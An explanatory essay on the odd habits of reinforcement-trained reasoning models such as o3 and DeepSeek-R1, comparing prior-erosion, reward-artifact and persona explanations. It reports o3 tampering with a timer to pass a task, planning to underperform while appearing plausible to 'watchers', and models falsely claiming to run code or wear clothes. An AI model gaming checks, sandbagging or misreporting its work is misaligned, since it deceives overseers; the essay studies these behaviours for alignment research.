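# What the odd habits of heavily reinforcement-trained reasoning models show about their pretraining on human text

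## How are reasoning models trained, and which of their quirks are in question?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before it answers a question. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and by the spring of 2025 Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released their own. These models were far better than earlier chatbots at mathematics and programming. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's own outputs more or less likely according to a score called the reward. The models also had strange habits. They used words in senses of their own, reported work they had never done and cheated on programming tasks, and some insulted themselves at length when they got stuck.

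Explaining such a habit requires working out which stage of training could have produced it. The companies behind the most popular models publish little about these stages. DeepSeek has described its method in some detail, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has released the data and intermediate versions of its model Olmo 3 from every stage of training. Outsiders rely heavily on accounts like these, though they cannot check how closely the closed models follow the same order of stages.

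### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, a developer runs text through a neural network and adjusts the network to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess incurs a large penalty. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's equivalent run used 14.8 trillion. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

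The penalty does not favor one writer over another. The sentence "I have had this pain for a week" might open a patient's forum post, a scene in a novel or a case history in a textbook, and each would continue differently. The network lowers its penalty by inferring from the preceding text what kind of document it is and who is writing, then continuing as that person would, even with bad spelling or a bad temper. A base model therefore has no settled voice. Its pretrained prior is all the probabilities over text that it has learned by the end of pretraining, together with the range of writers and characters behind them.

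The pretraining data is only approximately "human text". Guo and colleagues did not deliberately include synthetic data when pretraining DeepSeek's base model, but they found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A habit that sounds like a machine may therefore have come from those pages. The pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which the team believes enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions that RL could later select.

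A chatbot is one use of such a predictor. If a developer gives a base model a transcript in which a user questions a helpful AI, and stops where the AI is about to speak, the model will write the AI's lines. The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in the essay "Simulators", published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. As Scott Alexander summarized the essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus held that a language model is a simulator, which can produce the words of an agent, an oracle or a fool without being any of them, much as a novelist is none of the people in the novel. Earlier theorists had argued over whether an advanced AI would be, for instance, an agent with goals or an oracle that answers questions. A character that the model simulates is called a persona, and the persona that users normally meet is the Assistant. Anthropic has since developed the idea into the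 persona selection model, a theory of what later training does to the Assistant.

### More imitation: midtraining and supervised fine-tuning

Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into a product. The task is still to predict the next token, but the data changes. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, and they label more than half of the mix synthetic. A little over 8 percent of the mix was worked reasoning, much of it taken from earlier reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. So by the time RL begins, a model like Olmo 3 has already been trained on a good deal of chain of thought written by other models.

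In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate chosen example outputs, usually complete conversations with the Assistant. For a reasoning model, the examples include the chain of thought, so this stage shapes it directly. Most of the reasoning in Olmo 3's roughly 2.3 million examples came from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples with excessive repetition, mentions of other developers or too many Chinese characters. These are habits of the source models that Olmo 3 could otherwise have learned by imitation.

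DeepSeek's case shows how much of a model's style can come from this stage. The company first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, with no SFT. R1-Zero tended to write "we" in its reasoning, or to avoid the first person entirely. Human annotators then rewrote some of this reasoning in a natural, conversational style to train the released model, R1. A language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. R1 wrote "I" much more often. Guo and colleagues give a commercial motive, that users find first-person thinking more engaging, and they warn readers that the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's chatty first person is therefore at least partly the result of an editorial decision rather than a habit left over from pretraining.

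### Reinforcement learning, from preferences and from outcomes

In RL from human preferences, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then uses RL to push the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Often a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by DeepSeek-V3 with the answers in random order. The reward model scored only R1's final summary, because the team wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Guo and colleagues also used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. They found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers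 did not intend.

At this stage, Olmo 3's developers trained directly on pairs of outputs instead of using a reward model. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred output in each pair, and a very small one wrote the rejected output. Both outputs included reasoning, so in this case the preference data did cover the chain of thought. Human preferences played no part in choosing which output was preferred.

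Some developers use similar methods to give the Assistant a personality. Lambert calls this character training in *Crafting Model Character and Products* and notes that Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3. The model writes questions about a desired trait, such as curiosity, then answers them and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. When Anthropic first showed users Claude's thought process, it said the thinking sounded more detached than Claude's answers because the company had not applied its standard character training to the thought process.

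Outcome-based RL, the stage that set the new models apart, scores only the final result. A program compares the last line of a mathematics solution with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for a correct result and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the right markers. It did not reward the model for how that reasoning read.

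The procedure, group relative policy optimization, goes as follows. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt i receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps of 32 questions each, and R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

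Rewarding only the result thoroughly changes the chain of thought, even though the reward does not score its content. Every token in a successful attempt receives credit, whether or not it helped, so a mannerism that happens to accompany right answers can spread, and training does not discourage one that doesn't lower the reward. R1-Zero began to write "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For R1, the team scored the chain of thought only for its language, adding a reward equal to the share of its words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

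Most versions of RL for language models also penalize the model for moving away from a fixed reference copy. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference were the base model, the penalty would discourage the model from moving far from what it learned in pretraining. DeepSeek applied the penalty loosely, setting its coefficient at 0.001 and replacing the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty from Olmo 3's RL, which they say is common practice, and saw no instability. No explicit term therefore kept Olmo 3 near what it had learned from text, so it could drift, though this doesn't show that it drifted far.

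### Safety training

Safety training draws on all of these methods, but developers differ over whether it should touch the chain of thought. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and this model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into o1's hidden reasoning because it wanted to be able to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation, in a passage quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

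Three months later, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a method that teaches the o-series models the text of safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before they answer. The two statements are in tension, because training a model to go through the rules in its reasoning shapes its chain of thought, even if no reward model takes that chain of thought as input.

Developers can also expose the chain of thought to the training signal by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic did this in about 8 percent of episodes for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it was at least the second such accident. A developer's statement that it left the reasoning alone is therefore good evidence of what it intended, but the actual training may have differed.

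### The models and the quirks

Most of the habits in question come from a handful of models. OpenAI announced o1-preview in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on September 12, 2024, and released the full o1 that December. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March (as an experimental version) and OpenAI's o3 in April. All are now several generations old, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3. Outsiders know much more about how some of these models were trained than others. In the system card for o3, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI mentions "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" and broad categories of data, but doesn't list the rewards. DeepSeek and Anthropic showed users their models' reasoning, while OpenAI did not.

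A quirk, for present purposes, is a recurrent trait that the developer did not intend and that a human writer in the same position would seldom show. These are the main ones:

- In its chain of thought o3 used ordinary words, "disclaim" and "vantage" among them, in ways that no dictionary records.
- R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese partway through a problem.
- Later ChatGPT models brought goblins into answers about other subjects.
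- o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own, and a Claude model in charge of a small shop told a customer that it was wearing a blazer.
- Gemini models insulted themselves when a coding task went badly.
- Given the job of making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster, o3 sometimes altered the timer, as OpenAI relates from tests by the nonprofit METR.
- DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length about easy questions, and other models fell into repeating the same words.

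Each of these habits raises two questions, about what made it frequent and where its form came from. The answers can point to different stages of training. R1-Zero's mixing of languages, for example, went unchecked during RL because the reward ignored the language of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the use of English and Chinese in particular to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages.

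The other quirks are harder to attribute to either pretraining or RL, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same transcripts. Some think RL has moved the model away from human language, and they see each new oddity as a further loss of what it learned in pretraining. To others, the boasts and self-abuse look very human. They think the model learned these behaviors from characters in its pretraining text, and that later training failed to remove them or even encouraged them through a badly chosen reward. The question for each quirk is therefore whether it shows that RL has weakened what the model learned in pretraining or that this learning still shapes its output.

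## What would each explanation of the quirks predict?

People explain these quirks in three main ways. The first, prior erosion, is the view that RL in general moves a model away from human text, and more RL moves it further. Its proponents tend to see a strange word in a chain of thought as an early sign that models' reasoning will eventually become unreadable to people. The second view is that a quirk is a reward artifact. It comes from one identifiable reward, dataset or training stage and would be absent without it, which makes it more like a bug than a trend. The third is that a quirk is a persona-shaped trait, meaning that its form comes from a character the model learned in pretraining, regardless of what made the quirk frequent.

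A quirk can be both a reward artifact and a persona-shaped trait. Suppose a developer's graders prefer answers that sound certain. Training on their scores makes the model bluff more often, and it bluffs like a consultant who hasn't read the file, because the pretraining text contains many such people. The bluffing would be rare without the graders' preference, and it would sound different if the pretraining text contained different people. Prior erosion, at least in its strong version, is harder to reconcile with a persona-shaped trait, because a model that had kept little of what it learned from human text could hardly imitate a human bluffer convincingly.

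### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of the persona view is Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026), which builds on janus's idea that a language model is a simulator of characters. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters, and therefore many hypotheses about who the Assistant might be, such as a kind person, a rude one or a manipulator. Post-training then works like evidence, because training the model to give a certain response to a certain prompt raises the probability of the hypotheses that predict that response and lowers the probability of the others.

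A modest amount of training could bring out a character that pretraining had made available but rare. To use invented numbers, suppose the model starts with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is a bluffer, and each response that the developer reinforces is twice as likely to come from a bluffer as from a careful person. Ten such responses multiply the odds by 1,024, from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which raises the probability to about 91 percent. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this neatly.

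Under the persona selection model, one predicts what an AI model will do by asking what the Assistant would do, as one might with a character in a novel. Anthropic does not claim that this always works. Post-training can teach the Assistant new skills, such as the format for calling a software tool, and some odd inputs make the AI model stop writing as the Assistant. Anthropic also makes few claims about chains of thought, where many of the quirks appear. If the AI model generates its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking, the reasoning should stay readable, because characters in human text think in human language. If the chain of thought is only a calculation used to produce the Assistant's answer, the persona selection model does not imply that it will stay readable. Anthropic leaves open which is right. An alien-looking chain of thought would therefore not refute the persona selection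 model, but would show that it explains less than one might hope.

### From operating system to shoggoth

Anthropic sets out a range of answers to how much of a model's behavior the character explains. In the "operating system" view, at one end of the range, the language model is like a neutral simulation engine both before and after post-training, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On this view, post-training may add something simple, such as a filter that removes sexual content from any character's output, but it doesn't give the engine goals of its own.

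The "shoggoth" view is at the other end. It is named after a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that became a popular image for language models, in which the monster wears a friendly mask. On this view, the underlying model has its own goals, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. The model could drop the role, so knowing the Assistant's character well would not be enough to predict the model's behavior.

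The "router" view lies in between. Post-training may build a simple mechanism that picks which character to simulate. In Anthropic's example, a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model could learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to another character. The system as a whole would act to keep the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted it. Every reply would sound like a person, but the pattern of switching would come from the reward, so someone who read only single replies would miss the reward's effect.

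Anthropic's own experiments rule out the purest version of the operating system view. In one, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage written in a human's voice, in which a coin toss decides between a probability problem about dice and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The passage stopped just before the result. Claude continued with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and with the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the passage, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50 percent. A pure predictor should do the same whatever the Assistant prefers, so post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says. Defenders of the operating system view can reply that the Assistant's traits spread to other characters. Anthropic thinks that observations like this do little to settle which view is right.

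It gives two reasons to expect that characters explain a lot. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already had. The evidence on this is mixed. Language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to gain a new ability. Second, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can meet a new training objective by adapting that ability rather than building a new one, much as evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into many different limbs.

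Both reasons have limits. RL can produce goal-directed behavior with no human characters to draw on, since programs that began as random networks have reached superhuman play at Go without seeing a human game. Anthropic accepts that a massive increase in post-training would give a language model more room to develop goals that belong to no character, and would generally make it less similar to its base model. It adds that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that its researchers did not find the persona account becoming a weaker guide to behavior. This is an unmeasured impression from people who had found the account useful for years.

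### A character that training distorts

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the race to build superhuman AI, is the best-known story of what much more RL might do. It follows a series of models built by an imaginary company, OpenBrain. The pretrained model has what the scenario calls author-simulator circuitry, which can imitate any writer, and other circuitry that determines which writer to imitate. Training the model to be a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot fixes which writer it imitates, and the model acquires an identity. So far this is close to the persona selection model.

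The company then gives the model "agency training", which teaches it to succeed at long and difficult tasks but gradually distorts the identity. The model may come to understand "honest" in a way that no longer interferes with its tasks, so that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as a lie. Or it may keep the old meaning but give honesty less weight whenever a task is at stake. Habits that help with many tasks, such as acquiring information and impressing people, may start as ways of being helpful and become goals in themselves. In the later and more capable Agent-4, training has distorted the original identity beyond recognition.

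The scenario labels all this "best-guess speculation". Unlike the real reasoning models of 2025, its later models do much of their thinking in "neuralese", internal signals that never become text. When a model reasons in words, a developer can read its chain of thought, and the model is still using tokens that it first learned from people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, defended its account in the comments under Anthropic's essay. Sam Marks, who co-wrote the essay, had trouble telling whether the new goals that appear in the scenario belong to a worse Assistant or to a model that has stopped being the Assistant. Kokotajlo answered that they are the Assistant's, but that the distinction between the Assistant and the language model is breaking down by then, because RL has made the model quite different from a text predictor. A shoggoth does not take over in this account either.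 Marks suggested, and Kokotajlo fully agreed, that something descended from the Assistant persists but resembles any character in the pretraining text less and less, as the forelimbs of different mammals came to differ from one another and from their common ancestor's.

This makes the disagreement narrower than the slogans suggest. Both sides think that training starts from a human-like character and modifies it, and both use the same comparison with forelimbs. They disagree about how much RL has changed the character so far and how much it will. A human-sounding quirk in a model from 2025 is therefore weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario also predicts that early distortions of a human-like character will look human-like. A better test would be whether the quirks look less like the behavior of any person or fictional character with each more heavily trained model.

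The scenario also blurs the line between prior erosion and reward artifacts. Its models become dishonest because perfect honesty did not earn the highest scores and graders could check honesty in only a few areas, so the distortion comes from the reward. It still counts as erosion because nearly every demanding task applies some version of the same pressure, and a developer could not fix it by removing one bad reward.

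### Could the persona account explain anything?

A model's pretraining text contains almost every kind of character, including liars, saints and malfunctioning robots, so an account that can draw on all of them risks explaining any behavior. One commenter on Anthropic's essay made this objection about emergent misalignment, a finding that Anthropic counts among its best evidence. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model then began to express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. On the persona account, a person who inserts security holes into someone's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training raised the probability that the Assistant is malicious.

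The commenter asked what Anthropic would have said if the model had stayed friendly. Since most insecure code on the internet comes from well-meaning programmers who do not know any better, the company could have said that the persona account had correctly predicted a friendly but sloppy Assistant. The commenter argued that successful predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations of results already known.

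Marks replied that the training examples did not look like innocent mistakes. By Marks's estimate, about a sixth of them inserted, unprompted, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. Each example left the model only a few lines to fill in, and those lines always contained a vulnerability. Marks also argued that the right comparison is with the same model before the training, so the base rate of bad programmers does not matter. If malicious people are ten times as likely as others to write such code, seeing it should raise the probability of malice roughly tenfold from a low starting point, and the Assistant will still be friendly nearly all the time. That fits the result, since openly malicious replies became more common in these models but are still rare.

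Marks also gave a clearer example, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. The opposite result probably would not have supported the persona account, and the commenter agreed that this case was harder to explain away.

Marks is right about these experiments, where researchers chose the training data and could compare the model before and after. The objection is stronger for the quirks of commercial models. Marks conceded that such behavioral evidence is trickier, because what one should expect depends on how much weight pretraining carries relative to later training. Anthropic's explanation of inhuman mistakes adds to the difficulty. Its essay reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered that it was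 not, and then corrected itself. The company's best guess is that the model was trying to simulate a realistic Assistant and failing, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if human-like behavior confirms the account and inhuman behavior counts as a failed performance, neither can be evidence against it. Applying the account to a quirk therefore requires saying beforehand which character the model is drawing on and which other traits should then appear with the quirk.

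### What a reward does to the probability of one word

For RL with a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate how much a reward should change a model's outputs. Let a be the reference model, usually the model as it stood before RL, let r(y) be the reward for output y, and let β be the weight of the penalty. Training searches for the distribution q that maximizes

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ a)

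Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the solution by defining a distribution p:

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize equals β × (log Z − KL(q ‖ p)). Only the KL term depends on q, and it is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the best possible result of the training is p, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

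*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the old probability as a prior and the exponential as evidence from the reward. Anthropic's persona selection model uses the same kind of updating, but applies it to characters instead of outputs. The Bayesian view also shows why a reward artifact can resemble a persona. The old probability, which comes from pretraining and any imitation training that followed, makes some outputs much easier to promote than others, and the reward then determines which of them become common.

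Suppose that, at a given point in a response, the reference model would write a certain unusual word one time in a thousand, and that a response with the word earns 0.1 more reward than an otherwise identical one without it. At β = 0.02, the word's odds grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, from 1:999 to 148:999. Its probability rises from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 96 percent.

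| Penalty weight β | Factor exp(0.1/β) | New probability of the word |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | about 13% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | about 96% |

Nothing else about the model has to change. If one alternative word was twice as likely as another before the training and both earn equal rewards, it is still twice as likely afterwards. A small, steady preference that changes one choice can put a rare word in nearly every response without the model having abandoned human language. Halving β made an occasional mannerism nearly certain, so how often a quirk appears is also a poor guide to the size of the reward behind it.

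The example assumes that using the word itself increases the reward, as it might with a reward model trained on ratings from people who liked the word. A reward based only on correctness has a much weaker effect on the word's frequency. As β approaches zero, p approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which keeps the base model's correct outputs in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. Suppose that attempts containing the word succeed 60 percent of the time and other attempts 50 percent. The word's probability then rises from 0.1 percent to only about 0.12 percent (0.001 × 0.6/0.5). If a rare word becomes very common in a model whose rewards depend only on correctness, then either some other reward or dataset favored it or the training violated the formula's assumptions.

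### Where the formula stops applying

Developers often break those assumptions by training without the KL penalty that the formula needs. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system for language models, drops the penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of thought "can diverge significantly from the initial model". Olmo 3's developers dropped it as well. Dymetman points out that with β at zero, a right-or-wrong reward gives the same top score to every model that is always correct, so a model that keeps the base model's full variety of correct solutions scores no better than one that always repeats a single solution.

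Some developers keep the penalty but reset the reference model, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, which lets the changes compound. If two rounds of training at β = 0.02 both ran to their optimum, with a reset in between, the word in the example would gain a factor of 148 in each round, or about 22,000 in total, the same as in a single round at β = 0.01. After enough resets, the penalty only keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, so a preference too weak to matter in one round can eventually dominate.

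The last complication is that the reward does not score some choices, such as which of two equally good phrasings to use. Under the formula, the trained model makes these choices in the same proportions as the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress a drawback of this. Weakening the penalty does not help a correct solution that the reference model rarely writes, because it stays just as rare relative to the common ones. Without a penalty, nothing holds the proportions of unscored choices in place, so mannerisms that accompany right answers can spread by chance. This is the most plausible way for ordinary RL to cause general erosion, because most features of a chain of thought are unscored.

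Even a working penalty may not preserve the base model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, slight differences in reward make the optimal model produce effectively one solution. DeepSeek also rescaled the rewards within each group of attempts, so its coefficient is not quite the β of the formula. Dymetman finds a similar problem with right-or-wrong rewards when the network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. In a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one candidate model is right 93 percent of the time and stays close to the base model's balance among the correct outputs. Another is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same output 88 percent of the time. The second model scores higher once β falls below about 0.06.

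This kind of narrowing can occur without a loss of human form. A model that always gives the same solution is far from its base model in KL divergence, but that solution may still be one that a person wrote or could have written. GX-Chen and colleagues regard the collapse as a consequence of the objective that developers chose, and they restore much of the variety by adjusting the rewards. Prior erosion in the strong sense requires outputs that human writers would hardly ever have produced, not just less varied ones.

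### Five tests

Some of these predictions conflict, so evidence about the quirks can favor one explanation over another. Whether a quirk grows with more RL matters most for the prior erosion explanation. The best way to check is to compare saved versions of a model from a single training run, but outsiders can do this only for open models. Successive commercial models differ in their data and rewards as well as in the amount of RL, so a quirk that grows from one release to the next could have grown for any of these reasons.

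Quirks shared by models from different developers are hard to interpret because RL may push every model in the same direction, the models may have imitated a third model, or they may have learned the same idea of how an AI talks. A model trained on other companies' chains of thought, such as Olmo 3, can pick up their models' habits. Pretraining text also now contains a great deal of writing by and about earlier chatbots, which Anthropic believes already influences how newer assistants behave.

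Removing a suspected reward and retraining the model would nearly settle whether a quirk is a reward artifact, but usually only the developer can do this. The persona explanation is consistent with the quirk becoming less frequent without the reward, but it predicts that the quirk will keep its form wherever it still appears and that related traits of the same character will become more or less common along with it. A human-like form is evidence against strong erosion of the pretraining prior, but not against the reward-artifact explanation.

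If a quirk disappears while the developer keeps increasing RL, it was probably not an unavoidable effect of RL. But a developer can suppress a symptom, such as by penalizing one word, without removing its cause. Whether a similar quirk then appears elsewhere is better evidence. The table assumes the strong form of each explanation.

| Test | Prior erosion | Reward artifact | Persona-shaped trait |
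|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with RL | Grows with the total amount of RL, whatever the tasks | Grows only while training includes the responsible reward or data | Grows if training favors the character, and can shrink if it favors a different one |
| Similarity across developers | All heavily trained models become stranger, though the details may differ | Appears only where developers share the reward or data | Similar wherever models learned similar characters, unless a developer has trained the Assistant differently |
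| Dependence on one reward | Survives the removal of any single reward | Disappears or never develops without it | Frequency may depend on one reward, but form does not |
| Human-like form | Becomes less human as RL increases | No prediction | Resembles a recognizable kind of person, fictional character or AI, with related traits |
| Ease of removal | Hard to remove without less RL or a stronger tie to the base model; new oddities replace old ones | Easy once the developer finds the cause | Possible by training a different character; suppressing one symptom may leave related traits |

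## Why did OpenAI's o3 reason in words such as "disclaim" and "vantage"?

Much of o3's chain of thought is clipped but understandable English, but certain words appear where no English writer would put them. Working on a chemistry question, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" and, a little later, "Let's marinade." Considering whether anyone might be monitoring its work, it wrote that they "can inspect vantage of conversation". Other recurring words include "disclaim", "overshadow" and a capitalized "Myself". OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning, so most public examples come from excerpts that the company and outside testers chose to publish.

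o3 is the best-known case for prior erosion, because its reasoning seems to be leaving English behind just as that explanation predicts. But people often run together three separate oddities. o3 uses some words far too often, it has shifted the meaning of others, and it sometimes falls into filler repetition, writing the same few words over and over to no apparent purpose. These may have different causes, and the evidence ties them to different stages of training.

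### Overuse, shifted meanings and repetition

Overuse of words is the easiest of these habits to measure. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, led an earlier study that compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in web text from 2017. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes the figure for "marinade", which was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text. For "overshadow" the ratio reached about 60,000. Ratios like these look most dramatic for rare words. If people write "marinade" once in every ten million words (an invented but plausible rate), then o3 wrote it about once in every 1,200. Skeptics have complained that the published excerpts are the strangest ones available. They may be right, but the counts cover whole sets of transcripts and show that the words were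 common.

A high count does not show that a word has acquired a new meaning, because most of the uses may come from one stock phrase. One reader searched the published transcripts from a single test and found "marinade" 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

Shifted meanings are harder to detect because the words can be ordinary ones that fit their sentences. In an example from 1a3orn, o3 was planning to do badly on a task deliberately and wrote that it wanted to "appear plausible to watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking its work. A reader can follow this, but a search for statistically unusual words could easily miss it. Someone has to read many passages from different points in training to establish semantic drift, a gradual change in what a model uses a word to mean.

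Repeated filler words make the most famous excerpts so strange. One contains the string "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats several such words more than ten times. In another, o3 cycles through "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", writes "Ok I'm going insane", and then returns to its task in fairly normal sentences.

### What changed during capabilities training

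Finding out when the vocabulary arose requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training, and only OpenAI has these for o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a series of them in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which published the results on its alignment research blog in March. The checkpoints come from one portion of o3's capabilities RL, the training meant to make it better at difficult tasks. All of them predate any safety training, so safety training cannot explain what changed between them.

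The study tracks four terms, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", across five test scenarios. For each checkpoint, it reports how often a term referred to something outside the scenario's story. For example, if the story puts o3 in charge of a treatment plant, "scoreboard" could mean a display on the plant's wall or whatever system is grading the exercise. Early checkpoints rarely used the terms. Later ones used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to graders or monitors outside the story.

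In a scenario where o3 has to record readings above a permitted limit, the share of transcripts with the kind of reasoning that uses these terms rose steadily during RL, while the amount of text per transcript stayed about the same. The increase therefore isn't explained by longer output, which is common as RL goes on and makes most words more frequent. However, this result concerns what o3 was writing about, not the words themselves.

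The shift also has two possible explanations. o3 may have given "scoreboard" a new sense, or it may have begun to write about grading more often and used an existing word for the grader. The second explanation is enough for "watchers", which can refer to guards in the story or people outside it without changing its meaning. "Aggregator" is further from anything an English speaker would call a grading system. The study therefore shows a change in what the words referred to, but a change in meaning for only some of them.

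"Redwood" is a clearer case of changed meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. While testing GPT-5, METR noticed that the model sometimes wrongly named organizations such as Redwood as the source of an evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to apply "Redwood" to almost everything connected with AI safety or testing. In the five o3 scenarios, they found the word more often than "OpenAI", usually in passages about deception, evaluation or alignment. Sometimes o3 attached it to similar tasks that it seemed to remember and may have made up. The name of one organization had widened to cover a whole subject, much as "hoover" became the British word for any vacuum cleaner. RL had changed how the model used the word, but in a way familiar from human languages, so the word is poor evidence for prior erosion in the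 strong sense. The change still matters for monitoring, because anyone who took "Redwood" literally would misunderstand the model's reasoning.

Schoen suspects that "Myself" also has a special meaning. o3 reasons in what OpenAI calls the analysis channel, separate from the final answer, and Schoen thinks "Myself" often names the character who writes there, as distinct from ChatGPT, who talks to the user. One passage in the OpenAI post supports this reading: "Myself (analysis channel) is internal". But the same excerpt includes "Myself as ChatGPT", which merges the two characters. A critic who had read many of the transcripts found the word mostly interchangeable with "I" or "we". If Schoen is right, o3 had learned to distinguish two personas and had named one of them, but the published fragments are too ambiguous to settle the question.

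In comments on the LessWrong version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen says o3's reasoning is so nonlinear, and so dependent on the model's own vocabulary, that one transcript can fit several incompatible explanations of o3's behavior. Schoen quotes a passage about whether failing a test on purpose would look cunning or merely incompetent. It includes "But overshadow parted illusions:" followed by an ordinary point about how well ChatGPT usually performs. The argument still makes sense without the three odd words. The passage comes from before safety training, so the odd words were already present by then.

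### Where the repetition came from

Schoen later arranged for the release of a few more transcripts from the same point, after capabilities RL and before safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" are common in them, but long strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer than in the released o3. Schoen concluded that the extreme repetition came mostly from the safety stage. Schoen wrote that this was surprising because OpenAI's papers and statements had given the impression that safety training hardly affected how readable the reasoning was.

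The safety stage included deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for training models to reason about its safety rules. This method applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the chain of thought itself, so OpenAI was training the reasoning text directly when it became harder to read. Schoen does not explain how imitating examples could have had this effect. Perhaps the example outputs contained some of the filler that o3 already wrote occasionally, and o3 learned from them to write it more often.

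The evidence for Schoen's conclusion is thin, since it rests on a handful of public transcripts and on Schoen's own reading of many more that OpenAI has not released. The conclusion gains some weight because it does not help Schoen's own case, argued at length, that outcome-based RL makes meanings drift unless a developer takes steps to prevent it. The most extreme excerpts vividly illustrated what RL could do to language, but Schoen conceded that another stage of training produced much of their strangeness.

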